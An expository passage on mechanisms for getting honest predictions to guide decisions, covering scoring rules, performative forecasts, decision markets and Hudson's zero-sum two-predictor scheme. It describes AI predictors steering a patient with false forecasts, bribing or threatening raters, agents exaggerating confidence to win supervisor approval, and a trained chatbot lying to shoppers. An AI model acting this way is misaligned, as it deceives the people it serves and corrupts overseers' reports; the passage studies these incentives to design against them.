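One option is to divide the work between two predictors. The recommender names a treatment and gets a share of the patient's rating. The forecaster then predicts the outcomes of that treatment, and the clinic pays it by a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the log score. If the recommender names A, the forecaster's expected log score is −0.693 for an honest forecast and −1.060 for the 60-20-20 forecast. The forecaster has no incentive to favor a more predictable treatment because the choice has already been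 made. This arrangement works even if the two predictors have different information.

The clinic has to keep to that order, because if the patient reads the forecast before committing, the forecaster could profit by frightening her away from A towards something easier to predict. Oesterheld saw the same danger in letting the forecaster describe every treatment before the recommender speaks. He later pointed out that the design also works only for a decision maker who wants to maximise expected utility according to the recommender's beliefs. Hudson's own proposal, in which predictors compete on accuracy, allows for a wider range of preferences.

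In Oesterheld's other design, a single predictor reports an outcome distribution for every treatment, and the patient chooses the treatment whose distribution she likes best. The clinic calculates the average rating she would expect from that distribution and uses it as *m*. Once she has rated the result, the clinic pays the predictor by a decision scoring rule. Hudson asked how this differed from the *max rule*, under which the decision maker takes the action whose reported distribution she prefers. Oesterheld answered that it was the max rule, but with a payment based on her rating instead of a score for accuracy. An accuracy score could reward a predictor for misdescribing the best action.

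Hudson had argued that it is much safer for people to choose with the distributions in front of them than to let a utility function choose for them. Oesterheld replied that this couldn't count in favour of Hudson's method, because people can choose for themselves in both. That seems right, but the patient's choice is a weaker check here than it sounds. The predictor's payment depends on her later rating, so it only has to make the rows accurate enough to lead her to the treatment she will rate highest. It could give her the 60-20-20 row for A at no cost, as long as it expects her to choose A anyway. (Oesterheld added that a predictor with no idea of her values would have to report every row honestly.)

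This design also requires some judgement in advance. To calculate *m*, the patient has to put a number on every outcome in the row she chose, including those that won't happen to her. She can avoid this by paying the predictor a fixed share of her rating, but then it has no strict incentive to give her an accurate estimate of how well the treatment will turn out.

### Judging the outcome afterwards

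Oesterheld's main argument for these rules is that the patient doesn't need to specify a utility function in advance and only has to rate the one outcome she has experienced. In Hudson's approach, she has to compare whole distributions over outcomes, which are enormous in realistic cases. Oesterheld expected people to be much better at judging single outcomes, and worried that asking them to judge distributions would encourage predictors to find actions whose distributions only look good.

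An experiment with chatbots supports part of this argument. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained language models to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. Another language model played the shopper, decided what to buy and compared the service it got from different conversations. The researchers also scored each shopper's actual outcome: −1 for buying a product that lacked what the shopper needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on the price.

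When the shopper gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true result fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the models on offer had that resolution, when neither did. When the shopper gave feedback after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and the true result both rose, and the chatbot said that no model on offer was 8K. A study with human participants also favoured the later feedback.

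Training used simulated outcomes so that nobody had to live with a bad purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation don't encourage deception, as long as the chatbot's answer can't influence the simulated outcome. In the clinic, a simulation in which the patient ends up mute would reveal that the file leaves out speech. But the experiments covered shopping, restaurants and university courses, where it's fairly easy to tell whether a choice met a stated need. They also gave the chatbot no way to pressure the shopper after the sale.

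The predictor earns more whenever the rating goes up, whatever the reason. Hudson objected that if utility is whatever the decision maker later reports, this payment encourages bribery, threats and other ways of getting a better report. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the method can fail when an outcome changes the decision maker's utility function or her ability to report honestly. Suppose the predictor can recommend a drug that does nothing for the illness but makes the patient delighted with everything, so that she gives the top rating of 1.5. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor's expected payment for recommending the drug is 1.125, more than twice that for A.

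Some changes in the patient's values are harder to condemn. Suppose people who lose their speech get used to it, and she would eventually rate the mute cure at 1.2 instead of 0. Treatment C would then average 1.13, and the predictor would recommend it over A. Her later rating would be based on experience, while now she can only imagine being mute. Former patients in the survey by Upton and colleagues ranked voice lower than healthy people did, so she may be overestimating how much she would mind. But she would strongly object to C if anyone asked her today. Paying the predictor by her later rating gives that rating priority over her present objection, though nobody decided that it should.

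The objection is more serious when the predictor can recommend a wider range of actions. A predictor that must choose among three familiar treatments has little opportunity to bribe or threaten the patient. One that can write a plan of any length could include a bribe or threat, which someone would have to notice before carrying out the plan. The clinic could ask someone other than the patient to rate the result, but that person could also be bribed or threatened, and would know less about what the outcome was like for her.

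A patient also can't rate her own death, so if a treatment might kill her, somebody has to choose a number for that outcome in advance, and the advice may depend heavily on it. For example, a treatment might restore four in five patients to health and kill the rest. If death counts as 0, the treatment averages 1.2 and the predictor recommends it over A. If death counts as −5, it averages 0.2 and the predictor recommends A. Rating outcomes afterwards means the patient doesn't have to value most outcomes in advance, but somebody still has to value the ones she wouldn't survive.

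## One predictor reports what each action would lead to, and a human chooses

Suppose the predictor reports the probability of each outcome under each treatment, and the clinic rewards it only for accuracy. If the patient then chooses the treatment, nobody has to assign a utility to death, muteness or any other outcome. But the clinic can check only the predictions for the treatment she chooses.

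### Forecasts that change what they predict

A single forecast of how the patient will do would be simpler, but it could change the outcome it predicts. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a Covid forecast. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No forecast can then be correct, because a forecast of 90 per cent leads to distancing and few cases, and one of 10 per cent leads to many cases because nobody imposes distancing.

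In other cases, several forecasts can be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The table applies the quadratic score to the paper's formula for how readers react.

| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance after the forecast | Expected quadratic score |
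|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The first three forecasts are honest, because each matches the chance of a run once readers have seen it. But the AI scores highest by forecasting that a run is certain, which is slightly false and makes a run very likely. Even an AI that always chose an honest forecast would have no reason to prefer the forecast of 10 per cent to the forecast of 90 per cent.

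Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, including cases where only one honest forecast exists and another forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast that gives every outcome some probability is almost never both the highest-scoring and exactly honest. The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. For yes-or-no events that the forecast influences only to a limited degree, they can design scoring rules that make the error as small as they like, but they prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with yes-or-no predictions and audits.

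Conditional predictions avoid the problem in the Covid example. The forecaster can report that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions stay correct whatever the policymakers do. This works as long as the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing which action people choose. The prediction could fail if, for example, a report frightened a patient so much that she recovered more slowly.

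### The treatments she doesn't take

Suppose the patient will take one of the clinic's three treatments, and the clinic gives the predictor the log score for that treatment's row. The predictor knows the true probabilities. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Report | She takes | Predictor's expected score | Her average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rows honest | A | −0.693 | 0.5 |
| A has a 20% chance of recovery; B and C honest | B | −0.562 | 0.25 |
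| A and B each bring a healthy recovery in 1% of cases, no recovery in 4% and loss of speech in 95%; C honest | C | −0.325 | −0.45 |

In the last row, the patient values A and B at 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.465 and C at −0.45, so she picks C. The lie that earns the predictor the highest reward leads to the worst treatment, because C's result is the easiest to predict. If she later checked the forecast for C against the results of other patients who took C, she would find it accurate. The false forecasts for A and B don't reduce the predictor's reward, because she doesn't take either treatment.

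Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm introduced the problem in 2010 with an example that has the same probabilities as A and B. To get the patient to choose B by understating A, a predictor needs no information about her preferences except that she wants to recover. Steering her to C requires information about how she feels about losing her speech. The lie in the last row works only on patients who value the mute cure below −0.2. Given the same report, a patient who values it at 0.6 would value A and B at 0.58 and C at 0.54, so she would choose A or B. The clinic would then score a false row, and the predictor's expected score would be −3.91 if she chose A or −3.57 if she chose B.

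If the patient could refuse treatment, the predictor could score even higher. Given the report in the last row, she would go home, where she would certainly stay ill. A correct forecast of a certain outcome gets a log score of 0, the highest possible. Hudson mentions the extreme version of this incentive, in which the predictor benefits from a human's death because a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

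A model fitted to old patient records gets no reward for steering anyone, because its reports can't affect outcomes that have already been recorded. Hudson lists several ways in which steering could still arise. The model might search for the report with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep whichever models score best. A model trained only on past data might also continue to maximise its score once its reports affect decisions. These possibilities are not drawn from observations of deployed systems. But a clinic that kept training its predictor on scores from its current patients would reward any steering that occurred.

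### Two impossibility theorems

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes one definite action in response to a report, no scoring rule can give a predictor a strict reason to be honest about every action. For example, suppose two predictors agree that treatment A works half the time, but one believes treatment B works 25 per cent of the time and the other believes 20 per cent. The patient takes A whichever figure she reads for B, and both predictors expect the same results from A, so each report has the same expected score for both of them. The rule therefore can't give the first predictor a higher expected score for reporting 25 and the second a higher one for reporting 20, as a strictly proper rule would have to.

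The clinic could settle for a *quasi-strictly proper* rule, which gives the predictor a strict reason to be honest about the treatment the patient takes, and no reason to lie about the others. (The original definition counted it as a failure if the predictor understated one of two equally good treatments and the patient took the other. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, corrected this.)

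Othman and Sandholm's other theorem shows that no *symmetric* rule achieves even this when the patient follows the max rule and takes the treatment with her favourite row. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so if two outcomes swap places in both the report and the result, the payment stays the same. The log score and the quadratic score are both symmetric. Treatments A and B are enough for a proof:

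1. The payment can depend only on the row for the treatment she takes. Boeken and colleagues show that every proper rule for this setting has that form, apart from possible differences between actions, which symmetry excludes.
2. An honest row for A gives recovery and no recovery a probability of 0.5 each. By symmetry, it earns the same payment whichever happens. Call that payment *s*.
3. Suppose for a moment that A worked for only 10 per cent of patients, so that B was the better treatment. The predictor could write 0.5 for B instead of 0.25 and be sure of getting *s*. The rule must give it a strict reason not to, so an honest row for B must pay more than *s* on average.
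4. Now return to the real case, in which A works half the time. If the predictor is honest, the patient takes A and it gets *s*. If it describes A as worse than B and is honest about B, she takes B and it gets more than *s*. So it lies.

The theorem rules out only symmetric formulas, so Hudson and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say it shows that nobody can use a single agent's predictions to take the best available action with certainty.

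Under the max rule, the predictor reports honestly on the treatment the patient takes. Boeken and colleagues prove that this report can also be false if people may respond to reports in other ways. Suppose another patient takes B only if the predictor gives it at least a 30 per cent chance of recovery, and otherwise takes A. The predictor expects a score of −0.693 if it is honest and −0.568 if it reports 30 per cent for B, so it exaggerates her chance of recovery on B, the treatment she then takes.

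### A formula that depends on which outcome is good

With two outcomes, Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric rule that works. If the predictor reports a chance *p* of recovery for the treatment the patient takes, the clinic pays

2*p* − *p*² if she recovers, and −*p*² if she doesn't.

When the true chance is *q*, the expected score is 2*pq* − *p*², which equals *q*² − (*p* − *q*)². The predictor does best by reporting *q*, which gives it an expected score of *q*². That is 0.25 for A and 0.0625 for B, so it would lose 0.1875 by understating A's chance so that the human chooses B. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the score for a 50-50 forecast is no longer fixed: it is 0.75 if the patient recovers and −0.25 if she doesn't.

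Someone therefore has to tell the clinic which outcome is the good one. With two outcomes that is easy, but Chen and Kash's extension to any number of outcomes requires much more. It pays

2*U* · *u*(*o*) − *U*²,

where *u*(*o*) is the decision maker's utility for the outcome that occurred, and *U* is the average utility of the row she chose. To calculate *U*, the clinic needs a number for every outcome in that row. The formula is exactly twice the one by which the clinic sold the predictor shares in the patient's rating, so this is a decision scoring rule again. It can't detect a false row with the right average, and the clinic has to shift the patient's values so that none is negative.

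If the clinic gets the utilities wrong, the predictor will mislead the patient. Suppose the clinic counts any cure as 1 and everything else as 0. The predictor's expected utility is 0.81 if she takes C but only 0.25 if she takes A, so it will misdescribe A and B so that she chooses C. She still makes the final choice, but she bases it on false information, so the mistake in the utility function harms her much as it would if an agent were maximising that function.

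This is why Hudson cares so much about symmetry. A symmetric rule lets the clinic reward accuracy without anyone stating preferences over outcomes. Hudson's own way around the theorem is to keep the rule symmetric and add a second predictor.

### Taking every action with some probability

Chen and colleagues keep a single predictor and a symmetric score, but the decision maker can no longer be certain of taking the best action. She must choose at random, giving every action a probability above zero, and divide the predictor's score by the probability of the action she took.

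Suppose the patient takes the treatment she likes best with probability 0.98 and each of the others with probability 0.01. If she likes A best, its row contributes 0.98 × (−0.693/0.98) = −0.693 to the predictor's expected payment. The 0.98 cancels, as does the 0.01 for B and C, so the total is always the sum of the expected scores for the three rows.

| Report | A | B | C | Total expected payment |
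|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rows honest | −0.693 | −0.562 | −0.325 | −1.581 |
| The lie that leads her to favour C | −3.912 | −3.565 | −0.325 | −7.803 |

The predictor can't raise its expected score by changing which treatment she favours, and every false row lowers that score. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and gives the mark more weight when that question was less likely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any part of the exam.

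The patient's average loss looks small, since her expected value falls only from 0.5 to 0.488. But one patient in a hundred gets C, even though everyone involved knows it is the worst treatment for her. Chen and colleagues point out that the decision maker can bring the favoured action's probability as close to 1 as they like, but can never reduce the others to zero. This is because, as in the argument with the two predictors, the predictor has no reason to predict B's outcome correctly if the patient never takes B.

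People can't credibly promise to do this when some of the actions are bad enough. Once the reports are in, a patient who draws C has good reason to refuse it, and no decent clinic would insist. If the predictor foresees that, it no longer has an incentive to report honestly on C. Chen and colleagues note that the experts only need to believe the decision maker will score them this way. But a clinic that relied on a false belief would have to fool a predictor that may predict the staff's behavior better than the staff can.

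Hudson adds that the formula needs the exact probability with which people would take each action, which they may not know. Very small probabilities also require a lot of data. If C's probability were one in a million, the clinic would treat about a million patients for each one who took C. If C had no effect on that patient, the predictor's payment would be about −2.3 million.

Random choice is more reasonable for a minor decision that is repeated many times, such as which headline to show on a website. It is least suitable for the decisions that most worry people in AI safety, where trying one bad action could be a disaster.

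Boeken and colleagues offer another method for repeated decisions. Brier's penalty for a forecast *f*, when the true chance is *p*, averages

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part measures the forecast's error and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25 for A and 0.1875 for B, all of it from the second part, so the predictor can lower its expected penalty by steering the patient to B. If the predictor makes the same forecast for several similar patients, the clinic can estimate the error alone. It takes the squared gap between the forecast and the observed recovery rate, then subtracts the amount that chance would produce on average. If the clinic uses this estimate as the penalty, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero for any treatment.

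This removes the reward for steering and needs neither random choice nor utilities, but the clinic still can't test treatments that nobody takes. The predictor's expected payment is the same whether it is honest about both treatments or understates how well A works and is honest about B. It therefore has no incentive to mislead patients, but also none to predict A's results accurately. The method also needs at least two results for each treatment that patients take, so it can't be used for a decision made only once.

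### When an AI agent asks for approval

A similar conflict arises when an AI agent reports how confident it is and a person decides whether to let it act. For example, a coding agent might report a 92 per cent chance that its change is correct. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that gets a strictly proper score for its report and also gains from approval. With Brier's score, an agent whose true chance of success is *p* chooses the report *r* that maximises

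*v* · (chance of approval after reporting *r*) − (*r* − *p*)²,

where *v* is the value of approval to the agent, measured in the same units as accuracy.

In the paper's main example, *v* is 0.09 and the supervisor wants to approve any action with more than a 40 per cent chance of success. If the supervisor approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent with a true chance of only 0.15 will report 0.4, because it loses 0.0625 by lying and gains 0.09 from approval. Raising the threshold to 0.7 fixes this.

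| True chance of success | Cost of reporting 0.7 | Agent's report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.3 | Refused |
| 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.7 | Approved |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.7 | Approved |
| 0.8 | Not needed | 0.8 | Approved |

The supervisor now makes the right decision every time, even though every agent with a chance between 0.4 and 0.7 exaggerates. But the reports are useless for anything else, because someone who reads "0.7" can't tell whether the true figure is 0.45 or 0.7.

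Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the exaggeration is unavoidable if the supervisor wants the best decisions. If the supervisor instead approves each action with a probability equal to the report, nearly every agent adds 0.045 to its true chance of success, and anyone can subtract that to recover the true figure. But an agent with a 20 per cent chance of success would then get approval about a quarter of the time. The best rule has to separate good actions from bad ones sharply, which gives agents a reason to exaggerate. The chance of approval doesn't have to jump suddenly, though. In the example, it can rise in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.55 to certainty at 0.7, but a gentler line would lead to some wrong decisions.

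The supervisor must know how much the agent values approval and announce the rule in advance, and the outcome must be a simple success or failure. If approval were really worth 0.16 to the agent, a bar of 0.7 would approve agents whose true chance of success is as low as 0.3. In this example, no bar works once approval is worth more than 0.36, because some agents that the supervisor should refuse would then gain by claiming to be certain. A wrong assumption about the scoring formula can matter much less. In one case where the correct bar was 0.622, using 0.7 reduced the supervisor's payoff by only 0.0036, on a scale where success is worth 1 more than failure.

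*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's choice of action to the problem. It proves that if the most useful action sometimes has a true chance of success below the bar for approval, no agent can always choose the most useful action, report its true confidence and get approval. This follows almost directly from having a bar, and the paper's estimate of how hard exaggeration is to detect is more informative. The number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration. By the paper's formula, about 67 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.3 with error rates of 5 per cent, while an exaggeration of 0.03 may take about 6,700.

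The paper also reports an experiment with 540 configurations. All five of the paper's predictions held, and two further families of open-weight models gave the same results. The experiment used best-of-*n* sampling, which doesn't retrain the model, so the results support the claim that such rewards favour exaggerated reports but don't show that a model trained on them would learn to exaggerate.

One remedy in the paper is to have a separate critic report the confidence, and to reward the critic only for accuracy. The critic needs as much information as the agent has about the chance of success. The clinic's predictor already resembles such a critic, since the patient's choice affects its reward only through its accuracy score, but it can still raise that score by misleading her. The remedy works in the paper's model because the supervisor scores every report against an outcome, even if the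 agent didn't get approval. A software company can often do this by running its tests on a change it has rejected, but the clinic can't find out how this patient would have done on the treatments she didn't take.

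## Decision markets: a voted measure of welfare and traders' forecasts

A decision maker who can't check one predictor's claims about untried actions might let many predictors bet against each other, so that anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. The economist Robin Hanson designed a form of government, futarchy, around this idea. In *Futarchy*, he proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. Traders then bet on what the measure will be if a policy passes and if it fails. The policy becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise welfare.

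The organisers cancel any bet that depends on a policy nobody adopts. Suppose the clinic can stock only one treatment. Its patients vote for a measure that scores a healthy recovery 1.5, no recovery 0.5 and a cure with loss of speech 0. A share in treatment A pays the average score of next year's patients if the clinic stocks A. Otherwise, the buyer gets a refund. Traders who know the recovery rates will pay about 1 for a share in A, 0.75 for B and 0.05 for C, so the clinic stocks A.

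### What the written measure has to do

The voted welfare measure is a written utility function, and traders' forecasts replace an agent's internal ones. If the measure counted only cures, the clinic would stock C, because traders couldn't profit from knowing how C affects speech.

The measure also has to settle bets, so officials must be able to calculate it from things they can observe. Hanson thinks gross domestic product may be good enough, and that representatives could improve on it by including happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. He argues that people can easily tell a rich, satisfied nation from a poor, miserable one after the fact. That is true of large differences between countries, but most laws change welfare far less, so the two market prices being compared may differ by only a fraction of a per cent.

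Traders have no say in how much each part of the measure counts. Representatives also manage the measure over time, so a later legislature could change the weights, and traders would be betting partly on future politics.

### How a trader can profit by lying

Speculative markets often forecast well. Hanson's examples include orange juice futures, which improve on government weather forecasts, and election betting, which beats opinion polls. In a decision market, however, the forecasts determine which action people get to observe, whereas orange juice prices don't affect whether Florida has a frost.

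Chen and colleagues analyse a market in which traders take turns replacing the current forecast. Each trader's payment is the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, so traders expect to gain by making the forecast more accurate. In their example, the energy company will invest in whichever of solar and wind looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

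| Last trader's forecast | The company invests in | True chance of profit | Trader's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: solar 1/3, wind 2/5 | Wind | 2/5 | 0 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 0 | Solar | 1/3 | 2/9 |

The honest forecast leads the company to the better investment, but it earns nothing because the trader hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If the trader instead says that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar and the organisers never score the lie about wind. Under the quadratic score, the trader's forecast for solar then has an expected score of 5/9, compared with 3/9 for the forecast it replaced.

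A single predictor rewarded for accuracy steers people towards the action whose outcome is easiest to predict, whereas a trader steers them towards the action the market was most wrong about, regardless of how good it is.

Lying is most profitable just before the market closes. If another trader had time to put wind back to 2/5, the company would invest in wind and that trader would expect to earn 0.32. Traders who expect to act more than once may also mislead others early so they can make a larger correction later.

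Traders can overstate the prospects of a worse action as well as understate those of a better one. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. Suppose the market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B 80 per cent, and a trader knows that A's true chance is 79 per cent. An honest correction earns nothing, because the manager still hires B. If the trader reports 81 per cent for A, the manager hires A, and the trader expects to earn 0.071 under the quadratic score. The two-point exaggeration lowers the trader's expected score by much less than correcting most of the 19-point error raises it.

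Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make honesty each trader's best policy in such a market if the decision maker simply takes the action that looks best. This rules out even the asymmetric formula that works for a single predictor with two outcomes. That formula gives an expected score of *q*² − (*p* − *q*)² for a report *p* and a true chance *q*, and the *q*² rewards good advice. In a market, the trader's payment subtracts the score of the previous forecast, *p*₀, which leaves

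(*p*₀ − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)².

The *q*² cancels, so only the size of the correction matters. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites the same result but still describes using such markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

As with a single predictor, the decision maker can restore the incentive for honesty by giving every action some chance of being chosen. The smaller that chance, the more the organisers may have to pay, so their budget limits how reliably they can take the best action. If the largest ordinary payment is $1,000 and the budget is $100,000, every action needs at least a 1 per cent chance.

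### Whether prices show what a policy causes

Even honest traders can produce misleading prices. Because bets on a policy are cancelled if the decision maker doesn't choose it, traders estimate how things will go *given that* the policy is chosen, which may differ from what the policy would cause. In 2015, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gave the example of an invented election in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whichever candidate someone puts in office. The chance given that a particular candidate wins is different, because the election result is evidence about the state of the world.

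Hanson calls the problem *decision selection bias*. His *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Suppose traders think two cases are equally likely, but the board knows which is true and acts on it.

| | Share price if the executive stays | Share price if the executive goes | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 130 | 120 | Keep |
| Case 2 | 50 | 80 | Dismiss |
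| Average of the two cases | 90 | 100 | |
| Price in the decision market | 130 | 80 | |

The market prices correctly predict what will follow each decision, but shareholders who took them as advice and forced the board to keep the executive would get 90 on average instead of 100. *Decision Selection Bias* presents its own version of this example as a worst case and finds that the advice is rarely wrong when the two share prices are related in other ways.

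In June 2025, the blogger Dynomight used an example with two coins to argue that letting the market itself decide doesn't avoid the bias. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it's heads. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if their coin lands heads. The organisers reveal the truth about B a day before the market closes, then flip the coin with the higher price and refund the bets on the other.

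Before anyone knows whether B is the tails coin, A is the better coin. But a share in B is worth much more than 59 cents, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. A user of the play-money site Manifold set up this market, and *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B quickly rose to about 90 per cent.

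That market still makes the right choice in the end, because everyone knows the truth about B when it closes. Dynomight therefore proposed a second version, which Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, also analyses. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market at once and a 2 reveals the truth about B. The two are equally likely to come first, so a share in B should cost about 74 cents:

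0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.742.

The top of the fraction is the chance that the share pays out, and the bottom is the chance that the bet stands. If a 1 comes first, the organisers flip B, the worse coin. The loss here is only one percentage point, but B's shares would still cost more than A's, at 62 cents, if B had only a 45 per cent chance of being the heads coin.

Dynomight also claimed to prove that no payout formula can fix this. The proof resembles the earlier argument about two predictors who disagree only about an action nobody takes. It uses two traders who disagree only about what would happen if the final price were too low for the bets to stand, so no formula can make them bid differently. The proof shows that prices can't always reveal traders' full beliefs when the organisers cancel bets, but prices that are inaccurate estimates can still rank the policies correctly.

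### Hanson's remedies and the later critique

Hanson agrees that the coin prices are badly biased, but he argues that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders set the price and before someone decides. Organisers can prevent this by letting people with inside information trade, and by announcing the moment of decision just beforehand. In the boardroom example, if directors could trade, their trades would reveal which case was true. When the right time to decide is uncertain, Hanson would add waiting as a third option. A bet on B would then stand only if the organisers flipped B immediately, so its price would return to 59 cents.

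These remedies work if the organisers control the timing and insiders will reveal what they know. Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to decide. Traders would look only at prices for the coin-flip case. In the boardroom example, those prices would be 90 and 100, which correctly favour dismissal.

Because random changes could be expensive, *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting 5 per cent of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. This is much cheaper but can leave most of the bias. If the board randomly kept the executive in 5 per cent of the cases where it had meant to dismiss them, the price for keeping would fall only from 130 to about 126. The method works better when traders are almost sure that a change will pass, because most rejections are then random.

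Random decisions also make manipulation cheaper. Suppose a builder wants a contract worth $1 million, and the government rolls two dice before choosing between two bids. If both dice show one, a coin flip decides and the bets stand. Otherwise the bets are cancelled and the government follows the market's prices. The builder can keep the shares in its own bid overpriced and lose money only when the dice show a double one and the coin selects its bid, which happens on average once in 72 decisions. It could lose up to $70 million when that happens and still come out ahead on average. Traders who wanted to correct the price would have to tie up money for an equally rare payout.

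Critics have since argued that the market's control of the decision can create the bias without any outside information. Suppose welfare will be 100 in a boom and 60 in a slump, each equally likely, and a proposed opera house would lower it by 2 either way. If traders expect the market to approve luxuries in 80 per cent of booms and 20 per cent of slumps, they will forecast average welfare of 90 if the opera house is approved and 68 if it is rejected. The market therefore approves the opera house, even though it lowers welfare.

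Those exact prices couldn't last. If the opera house always passes, approval no longer signals a boom, so the price of bets on approval would fall to 78. But traders might still believe that the market would reject an opera house only if someone had discovered a slump, and so price bets on rejection at 60. The opera house would then pass, the organisers would cancel the bets on rejection, and nobody would find out that rejecting it would have brought 80 on average.

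A rich trader could profit by buying shares in rejection until their price passed 78, because she knows her own purchases aren't evidence of a slump. If the price rose steadily, she would pay an average of about 69 for shares worth 80. But she would need enough money to outbid everyone who still took rejection as bad news. The critique therefore shows how a harmful belief could survive in a market, but not that this would normally happen.

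### What traders must know about the decision maker

In all these cases, traders have to consider why the decision maker would choose each option, which depends on what she wants as well as what she knows. Suppose half the clinic's patients value the mute cure at −0.5 and half at 0.6, and traders bet on how the next patient will rate her treatment. The patient knows her own values and chooses for herself. Patients who value the mute cure at −0.5 take A, and those who value it at 0.6 take C, which is worth 0.54 to them.

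A share in C therefore costs 0.54 and a share in A costs 0.50, but C is worth only 0.045 on average across all patients. (The organisers can let ratings go below zero here.) A patient of the first kind who took the prices as advice would choose the treatment she would most regret.

With a written measure of welfare, traders know how officials will score the outcome. But if a person makes the final choice, traders still have to predict when she would choose each policy. Insider trading would help only if she revealed her preferences to the market before deciding.

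### Markets in use

Manifold's users also used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who fixed his moves in advance and could bet during part of each round. The market played whichever move had the highest price and won the match 4–3. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* expresses doubt that this was a meaningful test, and a player who moved at random would win such a match half the time.

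*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets that forecast the results of experiments its author could run on himself. He then ran two of the experiments and scored the forecasts. Evidence of 0.836 bits would raise a 50 per cent probability to about 64 per cent, but he calls the calculation very bad statistical practice.

Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported in October 2026 that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 cryptocurrency organisations, whose members hold tokens and make decisions together online. These figures measure how widely people use the markets, not whether the markets lead to better decisions than a vote would have.

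Many of these markets also avoid the hardest part of futarchy, agreeing on a measure of welfare, because traders bet on the price of the organisation's token instead. Even with this simple measure, the person who proposes a policy may be able to raise the token's price in trades that count only if the policy passes, without making the token more valuable. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways to do this and concludes that, for now, human reviewers need to screen proposals.

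## Two predictors scored against each other

Decision markets pay traders for improving on an earlier forecast, which can reward them for steering the decision. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* also proposes scoring each predictor on how much it beats another forecast, but that forecast comes from a rival that knows just as much. Neither predictor can then expect to beat the other by more under one action than under another, so neither gains by influencing which action is chosen.

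Hudson's mechanism has four steps:

1. Two predictors each report an outcome distribution for every action, without seeing the other's report.
2. For each action, the decision maker compares the two rows and believes the one she likes better.
3. She takes the action whose believed row she likes best.
4. When the outcome is known, each predictor gets its accuracy score for that action minus the other's.

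If she takes an action and outcome *o* follows, Predictor 1 receives

*s*(*p*₁, *o*) − *s*(*p*₂, *o*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rows for that action and *s* is any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, such as the log score. Predictor 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign, which is why Hudson calls the scoring *zero-sum*. With more than two predictors, each gets its own score minus the average of the others'. Nobody has to say how good any outcome is.

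*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) describes a nearly identical formula that Kilgour and Gerchak published in 2004. It let forecasters pay each other for accuracy, so the organiser paid nothing. Hudson's contribution was to show what the formula does when the forecasts also determine which action people take.

### The clinic with two predictors

Suppose both predictors lead the patient to C by falsely reporting that A and B nearly always take away speech. She takes C, which both described correctly, so both score 0. But if Predictor 1 reports A truthfully, the patient believes the better of the two rows for A and takes A. Predictor 1's accurate row has an expected log score of −0.693 and Predictor 2's false row has −3.912, so Predictor 1 gains 3.22.

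| Predictor 1 reports | Predictor 2 reports | She takes | Predictor 1 expects | Predictor 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lie that leads to C | The same lie | C | 0 | 0 |
| The truth about A | The lie that leads to C | A | 3.22 | −3.22 |
| The truth | The truth | A | 0 | 0 |
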